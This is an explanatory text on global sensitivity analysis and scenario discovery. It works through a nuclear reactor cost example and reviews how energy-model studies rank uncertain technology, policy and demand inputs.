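Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. The analyst picks a random starting point and changes the inputs one after another in random order, without putting them back. Each such path is a trajectory. Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the size of the step:

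EE = (output after the step − output before the step) / Δ

Analysts usually scale each input's range to run from 0 to 1 and often use a step, Δ, of two-thirds of the range. In the reactor example, each step covers the whole range, so Δ is 1 and the elementary effect equals the change in cost.

One trajectory might start at the worst case, raise the learning rate, increase the budget and then remove the delay. The cost falls from 82.7 to 66.9, 44.8 and then 26.2, so learning has the smallest effect, 15.8, compared with 22.1 for funding and 18.6 for the delay. A second trajectory might start at the best case and worsen the inputs in the same order, raising the cost from 26.2 to 53.1, 72.9 and then 82.7. In this trajectory, learning has the largest effect, 26.9, and the delay has the smallest, 9.8. Averaging the two trajectories gives about 21.4 for learning, 20.9 for funding and 14.2 for the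 delay.

The average, written μ*, ignores plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, an input that raised the output by 10 in half the steps and lowered it by 10 in the other half would average zero and appear to have no effect, as *The Uranie platform* (2018) explains. Over all the possible steps in the reactor example, μ* is 22.0 for learning, 20.3 for funding and 14.9 for the delay.

The standard deviation of the elementary effects, σ, measures how much an input's effect varies from place to place. The effect of learning ranges from 15.8 to 26.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A large σ means that the input interacts with others or that its effect is curved, and the method cannot distinguish between these. (In the reactor example it must be interaction, because an input with only two values has no curve.)

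Morris screening is good at finding inputs that have little effect. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, applied it to a simple flood model with eight inputs. After 45 runs, they found that three inputs, including the river's width, had no noticeable effect on either the height of the flood or the cost of the dyke. They fixed those three at typical values and studied the other five with methods that need more computation.

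### Dividing up the variance

Morris screening ranks the inputs but does not say what share of the uncertainty each one causes. Sobol's method does, using the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The eight costs have a mean of 58.3 and a variance of 284. When the inputs are independent, the variance divides exactly into parts:

Var(Y) = V_L + V_F + V_D + V_LF + V_LD + V_FD + V_LFD

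Y is the output, here the cost, and L, F and D stand for learning, funding and delay. V_L is the part due to learning alone, V_LF is the part due to the interaction of learning and funding, and V_LFD is the part due to the interaction of all three.

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that it explains alone:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X_i] is the average output when input i is fixed and the others vary. The average cost is 69.3 at a learning rate of 10% and 47.3 at 20%. Each is 11 away from the overall mean, so the variance of these two averages is 11² = 121. Dividing this by the total variance of 284 gives a first-order index of 0.43 for learning. The same calculation gives 0.36 for funding and 0.19 for the delay.

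The three indices add up to 0.98, so interactions account for only 2% of the variance. Separating all the interactions gets harder as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs make seven parts, but ten make 1,023. Analysts therefore usually calculate a total index, which combines everything that involves a given input:

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

X_~i means all the inputs except i. To calculate the total index of the learning rate, the analyst fixes funding and the delay, finds the variance that remains as the learning rate changes, and averages this over the four combinations of funding and delay. The result is 125, which gives a total index of 0.44. The total indices are 0.38 for funding and 0.20 for the delay.

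An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning the input's true value, so it helps the analyst decide what to study next. If an input's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix that input at any value in its range without changing the result much. An input with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly through its interactions with other inputs.

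Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *sensobol*, using a version of the logistic growth model in which a population grows in discrete steps towards a ceiling. The growth rate has a first-order index of 0.03 but a total index of 0.76. Its interaction with the initial population accounts for about 67% of the variance, while all the first-order effects together account for about a quarter. However, the growth rate averages 1.7 per step, fast enough for the population to overshoot the ceiling and fall back. Odenweller and colleagues used a similar formula for hydrogen, but with much slower growth, so their model would not show this kind of interaction.

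Variance is based on squared effects, so it exaggerates the differences between inputs. On average, changing the learning rate moves the cost about 1.5 times as much as changing the delay does, but learning's share of the variance is 2.2 times as large (0.43 against 0.19). Reading these shares as effect sizes would therefore underrate the delay.

### A different output, a different ranking

A ministry with a price threshold may care less about the exact cost than about whether the reactor meets the threshold. The output is then 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the rankings change:

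| Output | Index | Learning | Funding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | First-order | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| | Total | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Success at 60 | First-order | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| | Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success at 50 | First-order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| | Total | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Success at 40 | First-order | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| | Total | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

The reactor needs any two of the three favourable values to reach 60. To reach 50, it needs both the higher learning rate and the larger budget, regardless of the delay. To reach 40, it needs all three.

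At a threshold of 50, the overall success rate is 1/4, so the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The success rate is zero with the lower learning rate and 1/2 with the higher one. Each is 1/4 away from the overall rate, so learning alone explains a variance of 1/16, or a third of the total. Funding alone explains another third, and the interaction between learning and funding, which was negligible for the cost, explains the remaining third.

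The delay has the smallest effect on the cost. It ties for the largest effect at thresholds of 60 and 40 but has no effect at 50. A ministry that asks which input matters most without naming an output could therefore get any of these rankings.

The ranking depends just as much on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the possible delay were five years instead of four, the reactor with the higher learning rate, the larger budget and the delay would cost 51.2, exceeding the threshold of 50. Success would then require all three favourable values, and the delay's total index would rise from 0 to 4/7. With a continuous range of values for each input, the index would change less abruptly, but the ranking would still depend on where each range ended.

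An input can rank first by its effect on the cost without changing which policy is better. In the worst case, the larger budget brings the cost to 68.4, while removing the delay brings it to 72.9. At the higher learning rate, the costs are 44.8 and 51.2, respectively. The larger budget lowers the cost more in both cases, so the learning rate does not change the choice between the two policies, although it has the largest effect on the cost. An analyst comparing two policies should therefore also rank the inputs by their effect on the difference in cost between them.

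In larger models, the ranking also depends on which output is measured. In Iooss and Lemaître's flood model, dyke height has the second-largest effect on the level of the flood relative to the dyke, but the fourth-largest first-order effect on cost. *A Framework for Comparative Morris Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Gusa, Asmar and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 inputs to a regional energy model by their effect on six outputs. Gas capacity had the largest effect on annual cost, the capacity of the link to a neighbouring grid had the largest effect on emissions, and electricity demand had the largest effect on the share of fossil power.

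Averaged over the six outputs, gas capacity came first (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) and demand second (0.56). But Gusa and colleagues varied gas capacity by 10% in each direction and demand by only 5%. With equal ranges, demand would probably have come first.

The choice of sensitivity analysis method may matter less than the choice of input ranges. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven global methods to three environmental models and found that the rankings generally agreed closely. They describe the choice of input ranges as particularly critical, and discuss repeating the whole analysis with several plausible sets of ranges to check whether the ranking holds.

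### How many runs each method takes

For k inputs, a one-at-a-time analysis takes at least k + 1 runs, one for the base case and one for each change. Morris screening with r trajectories takes r(k + 1) runs. Measuring every effect with a separate pair of runs would take 2rk, as *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) notes, but in a trajectory the run that ends one step also starts the next. That study used Morris screening because its model was too slow for a variance-based method.

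Many analysts use between four and ten trajectories. Gusa and colleagues used 30, which took 900 runs for their 29 inputs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which studied a model of human physiology, used 20 trajectories for seven inputs, or 160 runs for each set-up. It left out any step for which either run had failed its quality checks, a sensible precaution when a model sometimes produces invalid results.

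The usual way to estimate first-order and total Sobol indices for k inputs takes N(k + 2) runs. The analyst draws two independent sets of N random cases, A and B, then makes another set for each input by copying A and replacing that input's values with those from B. Each case in the new set differs from its partner in A only in that input, so the differences between their outputs give the input's total index. Each case shares only that input with its partner in B, so the extent to which their outputs rise and fall together gives the first-order index.

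N often has to be in the thousands. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating a single index with an uncertainty of 10% can take about 10,000 runs. With too few runs, chance can make an unimportant input look important. One safeguard is to add a dummy input that doesn't affect the model's output. In a test with 10,240 runs, Puy and colleagues could not distinguish an input with an estimated total index of 0.035 from the dummy.

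When the model is slow, an emulator can replace most of these runs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tested this in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, using a model of metal strength with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave almost the same Sobol indices as two million runs of the model itself. Estimating the indices directly was more accurate than using the emulator only with tens of thousands of runs.

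Iooss and Lemaître fitted an emulator to 100 runs of their flood model, and the emulator's sensitivity indices were within 17% of those from the full model. Both models are fairly simple, and a model with sudden jumps may need far more runs. The change from failure to success is such a jump, so it is usually better to emulate the cost and then apply the threshold to it than to emulate success directly.

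Morris screening also did well on the metal model. With only 44 runs, it identified the same three most influential inputs as the analysis with two million runs, though it could not give their shares of the variance.

### Density-based measures

Variance is a poor summary of uncertainty when a few extreme results dominate it. Suppose the reactor also has a 1% chance of a construction fault that raises its cost to 300. The fault would have a first-order index of about 0.67, well ahead of learning, although 99% of the runs would not include it. That ranking is useful to a treasury worried about a ruinous overrun, but misleading for a ministry that wants to know what determines the cost in ordinary circumstances.

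A density-based measure uses the whole distribution of the output instead of its variance. The usual one is

δ_i = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | X_i)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the output, a curve that shows how likely each value is, and f(y | X_i) is the same curve when input i has a known value. The integral is the area between the two curves. Averaging that area over the possible values of the input and halving it gives δ, which lies between 0 and 1. For the construction fault, δ is only about 0.02, because the fault is rare and ruling it out barely changes the distribution.

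Density-based measures can also detect an input that a first-order index misses. An input that makes the cost far more uncertain without changing its average would have a first-order index of zero. Bosetti, Marangoni and colleagues write in *Sensitivity to Energy Technology Costs* that a density-based measure is zero only if the output does not depend on the input at all. Such a measure also suits an output with two peaks, such as the hydrogen results for 2038.

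Another advantage of δ, as Francom and Nachtsheim point out, is that it stays the same when we take the logarithm of the output, whereas the Sobol indices can change a good deal. In the reactor example, using the logarithm of the cost raises the share of the variance due to interactions from 2% to 9%.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. In the metal model, the input ranked second by variance ranked third by δ, and the three leading inputs were closer together. But δ is harder to interpret than a share of the variance, and it does not identify which inputs interact. It also needs enough runs to draw smooth curves. For the eight reactor costs, δ is 1/2 for every input, because all eight costs are different and knowing any one input rules out exactly four of them.

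Bosetti and colleagues also use a measure based on cumulative distributions, which show the chance that the output is below each value. The measure depends on how far apart the curves are, so it works better when there are few distinct values. For the eight costs, it is 0.375 for learning and 0.25 each for funding and the delay.

### Shapley effects for inputs that depend on each other

Sobol indices assume that the inputs are independent. In the earlier cross-impact example, however, a larger budget usually came with faster licensing. Using that example's four probabilities for the reactor's budget and delay, with the learning rate still independent, gives the following results for the cost:

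| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Funding | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Delay | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The first-order indices add up to about 1.4, so they can no longer be separate shares of the variance. Funding and the delay also have total indices smaller than their first-order indices, which cannot happen with independent inputs. This happens here because the budget is a good predictor of the delay. Funding's first-order index includes both effects, while its total index includes only the part that the other inputs could not have predicted.

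Shapley effects divide the shared part fairly among the inputs, using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the true values of the inputs are revealed one at a time, each input gets credit for the additional share of the variance explained when its value is revealed. An input's Shapley effect is the average of that credit over every possible order.

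Funding explains 58% of the variance if an analyst reveals it first, and the delay then adds only 8 percentage points. If the analyst reveals the delay first, it explains 47% and funding adds 19 points. The table shows each input's average contribution over all six orders of the three inputs, and these averages add up to 1. Funding now ranks above learning, although the cost formula has not changed.

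Shapley effects also divide interactions equally among the inputs involved. With independent inputs and a threshold of 50, learning and funding would each get 1/2 and the delay would get 0. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) develops ways to estimate the effects for failures of this kind when the inputs are correlated. The calculation takes many runs, but Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, found that an emulator can make it practical for slow models.

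An input can have a high Shapley effect even if changing it would not change the output. If the cost did not depend on the delay, the delay would still have a Shapley effect above zero, because knowing the delay helps predict the budget. Shapley effects are therefore suitable for a company that cannot change the budget or the licensing rule. A ministry that controls both should vary them independently and use Sobol indices.

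### Choosing a method

| Method | Runs for k inputs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | k + 1 or more | To check the model for errors, or when the effects are known to add up |
| Morris screening | r(k + 1) | To find the unimportant inputs in a slow model |
| Sobol indices | N(k + 2), or fewer with an emulator | To measure shares of the variance and interactions between independent inputs |
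| Density-based measures | Many thousands, or fewer with an emulator | When the output is skewed or has several peaks |
| Shapley effects | Many thousands, or fewer with an emulator | When the inputs depend on each other |

Combining methods is often the best choice. Suppose a reactor model has 30 inputs and takes an hour to run on the only available computer. With N = 1,000, Sobol indices would take 32,000 runs, or more than three and a half years. Morris screening with ten trajectories would take 310 runs, or about 13 days. If only eight inputs turned out to matter, an analyst could fix the other 22 and fit an emulator to 800 runs, 100 for each remaining input, which would take another 33 days. The emulator could then supply the 10,000 runs needed for the Sobol indices of those eight inputs almost at once, and again for every threshold the ministry wanted to consider.

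## What the rankings show for energy technologies

Bosetti and colleagues compared three energy models using the same possible technology costs for 2030, taken from the expert surveys described earlier. The cost of building nuclear plants had the largest effect on carbon dioxide emissions in two models and almost none in the third. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how the models work and which policies they include.

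### Eight technology inputs in three models

The team ran each model with 740 combinations of eight inputs:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity, cost per kilowatt-hour | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.45 |
| Nuclear plant, capital cost per kilowatt | $385 | $1,534 | $5,728 |
| Biofuel, non-energy cost per gallon of petrol equivalent | $0.22 | $1.57 | $10.56 |
| Biofuel, conversion efficiency | 19% | 52% | 85% |
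| Electricity from biomass, non-energy cost per kilowatt-hour | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.23 |
| Electricity from biomass, conversion efficiency | 7% | 47% | 85% |
| Carbon capture, extra capital cost per kilowatt | $5 | $2,019 | $3,920 |
| Carbon capture, energy penalty | 0% | 22% | 43% |

They used importance sampling because very cheap reactors are unlikely but would change the results a great deal.

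GCAM simulates world energy markets in five-year steps and allocates market shares among technologies according to their costs. WITCH finds the best investments for each region of the world over the whole century, assuming perfect foresight. MARKAL_US finds the cheapest energy system for the United States up to 2050. The team ran every combination with no climate policy, a moderate emissions cap and a strict one, for a total of 2,220 runs per model.

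In the case with no climate policy, the main output was cumulative emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The capital cost of nuclear plants ranked first in GCAM and WITCH, and the three sensitivity measures largely agreed on the top three inputs.

A sensitivity index measures an input's share of the spread in results, not the size of that spread, so inputs with the same rank in two models can change carbon dioxide emissions by very different amounts. In GCAM, emissions stay near their 2015 level all century in some runs and double by 2100 in others. The spread in WITCH is much narrower. A cheap technology can take over a market in GCAM, so reactors dominate most electricity markets within a few decades if they cost $385 per kilowatt, and almost nobody builds them at the highest cost. WITCH makes it harder to replace one technology with another.

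Bosetti and colleagues conclude that research funders should not neglect advanced reactors. The ranking alone does not justify this, because it measures how much the results change with reactor cost, not how much research would change that cost. In the 2012 survey of nuclear specialists, most expected extra research money to have only a modest effect on cost.

### How mandates reduce the effect of cost

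In MARKAL_US, emissions varied about as much as in WITCH's results for the United States, but the first-order index of every input was close to zero. Bosetti and colleagues attribute this to the rules and constraints in the model. State mandates for renewable power and a tax credit for wind farms led to a lot of renewable generation by 2020, whatever the technologies cost. A federal standard required 36 billion gallons of biofuel by 2022. Existing reactors could also run for an extra twenty years, and old fossil fuel plants had no retirement dates, which left less room for new plants of any kind.

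A made-up example shows how a mandate can have this effect. Suppose solar and nuclear power each supply 20% of a country's electricity if they are expensive and 30% if they are cheap. The clean share is 40% if both are expensive, 50% if only one is cheap and 60% if both are cheap. Each cost explains half of the variance in the clean share, and there is no interaction.

If the government requires a clean share of at least 50%, making only one technology cheap no longer changes the share, because the mandate already guarantees that much. The share rises to 60% only if both are cheap. Each cost alone explains a third of the variance in the share, and their interaction explains the remaining third. If eight technologies all had to be cheap before the share exceeded the mandate, each cost alone would explain only 1/255 of the variance, and interactions would explain 97%.

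Research that makes a single technology cheaper may therefore do little for emissions while a mandate is in force. If the government repeals the mandate, the technology's cost matters again, and a ranking from before the repeal may no longer hold. An analyst ranking technologies for an American research budget should check whether the model represents policy before or after the 2025 changes.

Only the eight inputs changed between the MARKAL_US runs, so if none had much effect alone, the variation in emissions must come from combinations of them. But eight inputs have 247 possible interactions, and 740 runs are too few to identify the important ones. The comparison with WITCH also cannot prove that the mandates are responsible, because the two models differ in many other ways. Running MARKAL_US again without the mandates would be a better test.

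### Nuclear power or biofuels

A cap largely fixes emissions, so for the other two policy cases Bosetti and colleagues looked at the cost of meeting the cap. Nuclear cost ranked first in GCAM, while biofuels ranked first in WITCH.

In GCAM, cheap reactors can supply up to 75% of the world's electricity by 2090, which makes it much cheaper to meet a cap. WITCH limits how much inflexible generation the grid can take, and both reactors and renewables count as inflexible. Nuclear power never exceeds 60% of electricity there, and renewables stay below about 20% even at the lowest solar cost. Cheap reactors therefore reduce the cost of meeting a cap less than in GCAM. Transport also still needs a substitute for oil, mainly biofuels, so the cost of biofuels has a large effect on the total cost.

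Some of the difference may come from how the models were set up. The non-energy cost of biofuels in 2005 was $10.60 per gallon in WITCH and $0.91 in GCAM, so the same cost in 2030 implied a different cost path in each model. WITCH also measures the cost of an emissions cap as lost consumption, while GCAM calculates it from the cost of each successive cut in emissions.

Within each model, the leading input was the same under both caps. It also stayed the same when the team changed the discount rate, which sets how much future costs count, or used the carbon price as the output. Someone using only WITCH could have run all these checks and concluded that biofuels were reliably the most important technology.

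### Energy demand against technology

*Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues, 2017) compared technology with broader social and economic trends. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are accounts of how the world might develop that climate researchers use as common starting points. The team began with a middle pathway and moved towards either a more sustainable world or one where cutting emissions and adapting to climate change are both harder. They divided the differences between the pathways into five groups of inputs and ran the same cases in six models.

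For each of the five groups, the team made one run that changed only that group and another that changed only the other four. The first run gives the group's individual effect. Comparing the second with a run that changes all five gives the group's total effect, including interactions. Each move takes 11 runs (five of each kind and one with every change), so two moves and the shared base case take 23.

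The table gives the median total effects on cumulative emissions from 2010 to 2050 without a climate policy, with the range across models in brackets:

| Inputs changed | Towards the sustainable world | Towards the more difficult world |
|---|---|---|
| Energy intensity (energy used per dollar of output) | −10% (−18 to −6) | +9% (2 to 29) |
| Income per person | +5% (3 to 8) | −9% (−21 to −3) |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2% (−8 to 0) | +4% (0 to 8) |
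| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to 2) | +2% (0 to 6) |
| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | 0% (−1 to 1) |
| All five | −12% (−20 to −5) | +13% (−3 to 31) |

The sustainable world is richer, which by itself would raise emissions by 8%. It also uses energy more efficiently, so the extra income adds only 5%. Energy intensity and income also had the largest effects with a carbon price and in the second half of the century.

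At first sight, this conflicts with the large effect of nuclear cost in GCAM and WITCH. The following identity helps to explain the difference:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

A 10% fall in any one factor cuts emissions by 10% if the others stay the same. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how far each factor moves. Population differs little between the pathways before 2050, so it has little effect. Low-carbon technology mainly changes the last factor, and the pathways assume fairly modest differences in it. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted for the size of the input changes, technology and fossil fuel resources gained importance.

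Bosetti and colleagues let the cost of reactors vary fifteenfold and did not include population, income or energy intensity among their inputs, so nuclear cost could rank first only among the eight technology inputs. They also measured shares of the spread over a much longer period, while the table gives percentage changes up to 2050. Both results can be right, because reactor costs could matter greatly if they varied that widely, and technology as a whole could matter less than energy demand under more moderate assumptions. The small effect of low-carbon technology in the table does not mean that research on it is a poor investment, because the pathways do not represent what a particular research budget would buy.

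### The models that banks use

Many banks and insurers use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. The NGFS runs its scenarios in three models: GCAM, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and REMIND-MAgPIE. All three use the same projections of population, economic growth and other social trends, but they give different results for the same climate target.

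In *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models*, Tang and Pianosi compared how 13 of the shared inputs relate to the results. They used PAWN, a measure that compares cumulative distributions.

For carbon capture from fossil fuels, total emissions, GDP and population had the highest scores in GCAM, while no input stood out in REMIND or MESSAGEix. Higher emissions went with more carbon capture in GCAM but less in the other two models. For the capital cost of renewable power, land-use change ranked first in all three models. The level of GDP was more influential in REMIND, and its growth rate was more influential in MESSAGEix.

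These scores measure association, not the effect of changing an input. Tang and Pianosi compared published results for different regions and years rather than rerunning the models. China has a large population and, in GCAM, a lot of carbon capture, which can raise the score for population even if a change in China's population would have little effect on carbon capture. It is also hard to see how land use would determine the price of a wind turbine. The two are more likely associated because both change steadily over the century.

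Tang and Pianosi suggest that a bank could choose the model whose relationships match its own beliefs. But they also warn that users can pick whichever projection suits them, and choosing a model by belief would make this easier to justify. Using all three models would be safer.

Differences between models also matter in larger sets of scenarios. In *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model*, Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green divided the variation in global scenarios among the three causes in their title. They found that differences between models explained much of the variation in hydro, solar and wind generation. They consider the guidance on carbon capture and hydrogen the least robust, because some combinations of climate ambition, scenario and model gave unusual results.

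### When several technologies fail

Fais, Keppo and colleagues, in *Impact of technology uncertainty on future low-carbon pathways in the UK*, asked what would happen if technologies failed. They considered five failures:

- Nobody builds new nuclear plants.
- Carbon capture never becomes available.
- The supply of bioenergy is less than a third of what the central case assumes.
- Renewable power stays expensive and cannot exceed about 50 gigawatts.
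- Households and companies are slow to adopt cleaner equipment and to reduce demand when prices rise.

Each failure either happens or does not, which gives 32 combinations. The team ran all of them in a model that finds the cheapest UK energy system within a carbon budget. The budget reflected the target at the time, an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. (The UK has since adopted a net-zero target, which leaves less room for failure.)

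| What fails | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five | Up to 2.4% |
| Any two | Up to 4.4% |
| Everything except carbon capture | Under 7% |
| Everything except renewables | About 13% |
| Everything except nuclear power | 33% |
| Nuclear, carbon capture and renewables, plus at least one of the other two | No way to meet the budget |

In this model, nuclear plants supply 66% of electricity in 2050 if no technology fails, but losing only nuclear adds little to the total cost because wind power costs about the same. A technology's market share is therefore a poor guide to how much its failure would cost. Nuclear had no such close substitute at the low end of GCAM's cost range, where reactors were so cheap that nothing could compete with them.

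When several technologies fail, the combined cost is usually higher than the sum of their separate costs. Losing nuclear power alone adds about £20 billion, and losing carbon capture as well adds about £40 billion more than the two separate costs combined. Losing renewables adds little cost alone, but a great deal if other sources of clean power have also failed. Carbon capture and bioenergy are an exception because the main effect of losing either one is to rule out power plants that burn biomass and capture the carbon, so losing both costs less than the sum.

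How large the problem looks depends on which output is used. With only nuclear power left, the total cost rises by a third, but the carbon price in 2050 rises from £244 per tonne to almost £38,000. The carbon price rises more because it reflects the most expensive tonne that the country has to cut, while the total cost covers the whole energy system. The three combinations that cannot meet the budget have no cost in the results, so an average over the remaining runs understates the damage from failure.

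### When policy and growth vary too

In *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture*, Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues (2026) used a newer version of WITCH to study machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their 36 inputs included subsidies and limits on growth as well as technology costs. They ran 3,000 samples under countries' current climate pledges and again under net-zero policies.

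The maximum growth rate and the size and timing of the peak subsidy had the largest effects on how much carbon dioxide the machines removed. Most technology costs had little effect. Subsidies mattered less under net-zero policies, which already give companies a reason to remove carbon. No run removed a billion tonnes a year by 2050 with a peak subsidy below $425 per tonne, and few did with a larger one.

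Chiani and colleagues chose wide subsidy ranges to explore possibilities, not to represent likely policy. This could have inflated the rank of subsidies, but the results were similar when the team left out peak subsidies above $1,000 per tonne. They also discarded 417 of the net-zero runs because the model had no solution for them. They tested only one model, so their ranking could change in another, as the ranking of biofuels did.

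Over short periods, fuel prices can affect energy costs more than technology costs do. In *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA*, Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) applied Morris screening to 342 inputs in a model of 48 American states in 2030. Fossil fuel prices had the largest effect on energy costs in most states. The cost of new technology mattered less than in many long-term studies, probably because it is less uncertain over five years than over thirty. In California, Maine, Massachusetts and New York, the state's renewable power mandate had the largest effect, partly because the team varied it from zero to the full target.

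When Barnes and colleagues counted methane as well as carbon dioxide, the top-ranked input in 38 states was the factor for converting methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. That factor is 27 to 30 for warming over a century and 81 to 83 for warming over twenty years. The choice of period is a decision about how to count emissions, so research on energy technology cannot settle it.

### What a ranking has to specify

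In several of these studies, including one with 342 inputs, a few inputs had much larger effects than the rest. But no single input stood out in MARKAL_US, or for carbon capture in two of the NGFS models. Energy demand often ranks high in long-term studies that include it. *Chances and barriers for Germany's low carbon transition* (2022), which used more than 1,500 runs to test 11 inputs, lists demand among the main drivers, along with carbon prices and the cost and potential of renewables.

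The speed of construction or growth also tends to rank high when analysts vary it. It ranked high for direct air capture, as did lead times in the global power model that Burton and colleagues used. This fits the earlier comparison of the reactor's budget and licence, where the speed of growth determined which policy reduced cost more.

Another leading input in the global power model was how quickly solar and wind lose market value as their share grows. They lose value because they push down electricity prices when it is sunny or windy. Burton and colleagues gave this input a deliberately wide range because there is little evidence from outside Europe and the United States. Its high rank therefore partly reflects this lack of evidence, and better data could lower the rank without any change in the electricity market.

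The technology that matters most varies much more between models and policies. Nuclear power led in GCAM, biofuels led in WITCH under a cap, and the loss of carbon capture or bioenergy was the most expensive single failure in the UK model. In GCAM and WITCH, with no climate policy and a nuclear capital cost between $385 and $5,728 per kilowatt, nuclear cost affects emissions more than the other seven technology inputs do. Calling it "the most important assumption" without stating those conditions is too vague to guide a budget. Licensing time was not one of the eight inputs, so a ministry cannot use the ranking to judge whether a quicker licence would matter more than a cheaper reactor.

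## Finding the combinations of conditions that lead to failure

A ranking shows which inputs are influential, but not the values at which a plan fails. In the eight-run reactor example with a success threshold of 50, the learning rate and funding tied as the most influential inputs. It would be more useful for a ministry to know that the reactor misses the threshold whenever the learning rate is 10% or the budget is the smaller of the two. Scenario discovery searches many model runs for simple conditions like these. Anyone can find them in a table of eight runs, but analysts need an algorithm when there are thirty inputs and thousands of runs.

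Scenario discovery starts from the results and works back to the drivers, whereas people who write scenarios by hand pick the main drivers first and then work out what follows. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that starting from the results can reveal surprising combinations that people miss when they narrow down the drivers too early.

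### Coverage and density

The algorithm describes failure by setting limits on one or more inputs. Analysts call the region inside the limits a box, and judge it by two measures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

Low coverage means that the reactor often fails in other ways too. Low density means that many runs in the box succeed. These are some boxes for the eight reactor runs:

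| Box | Failures | Successes | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6 | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Learning rate of 10% | 4 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Smaller budget | 4 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Four-year delay | 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% |

All the runs with a learning rate of 10% fail, and they account for four of the six failures. The same is true of the runs with the smaller budget, and every failure has at least one of these two conditions. The share of runs that fail is the same among those with the delay as in the full set, so knowing about the delay does not help to predict failure.

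A box should also be easy to understand, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. They usually count the boxes and the inputs each one limits. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use at most three or four boxes, each limiting two or three inputs.

The boxes depend on the success threshold. If the ministry would accept a cost of 60, only four runs fail. The box "learning rate of 10%" then contains three failures and one success, so its density falls from 100% to 75%. Some software can set the threshold automatically. OSeMOSYS-RDM, an energy-planning tool, has a preset that selects results above the 75th percentile. With this preset, a quarter of the runs would count as high-cost even if the ministry could afford all of them.

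An analyst can repeat the search with several thresholds and see which limits persist, though this produces more boxes to explain. The website Uncertain Futures describes another option: group runs by how their results develop over time, then look for the conditions behind each group. This needs no threshold, but the groups may not match what the ministry regards as success and failure.

### Peeling away the successes

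The most common algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side.

Suppose developing a reactor and licensing it each take between two and eight years, with every value equally likely. The reactor is late if the two together take more than ten years. The analyst runs the model 1,000 times and labels each run as late or on time. About 500 are late.

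If each slice contains 10% of the runs, PRIM has four choices for its first cut: the shortest or longest development times, or the shortest or longest licensing times. The 100 runs with the shortest development times, under 2.6 years, include only about five late reactors. Removing them raises the density from 50% to 55%. Removing the 100 longest development times would lower it to 45%. PRIM chooses the cut that leaves the highest density, in this case either the shortest development times or the shortest licensing times. It then makes the same comparison within the smaller box. Here it alternates between the two inputs, and passes close to these boxes on the way:

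| Development and licensing each take | Runs in the box | Late | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| More than 2.6 years | 810 | 490 | 98% | 60% |
| More than 3.2 years | 640 | 460 | 92% | 72% |
| More than 3.8 years | 490 | 410 | 82% | 84% |
| More than 5 years | 250 | 250 | 50% | 100% |

The method is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one bad cut does limited harm. After peeling, PRIM tries adding thin slices back, in case an earlier cut went too far.

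The analyst then chooses a box from the sequence. Kwakkel (2018) points out in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM itself maximises only density, so the analyst considers coverage and simplicity at this stage. A ministry that wants early warning of most delays might choose the 3.2-year box and accept false alarms. One that is considering an expensive remedy might prefer the 5-year box, where every reactor is late.

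PRIM needs an adjustment for inputs that come in categories, such as three possible licensing regimes. It can remove only a whole category at a time, which might discard a third of the runs, and searching for the highest density tends to produce such large cuts. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. This rule gave better coverage and density on 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain inputs.

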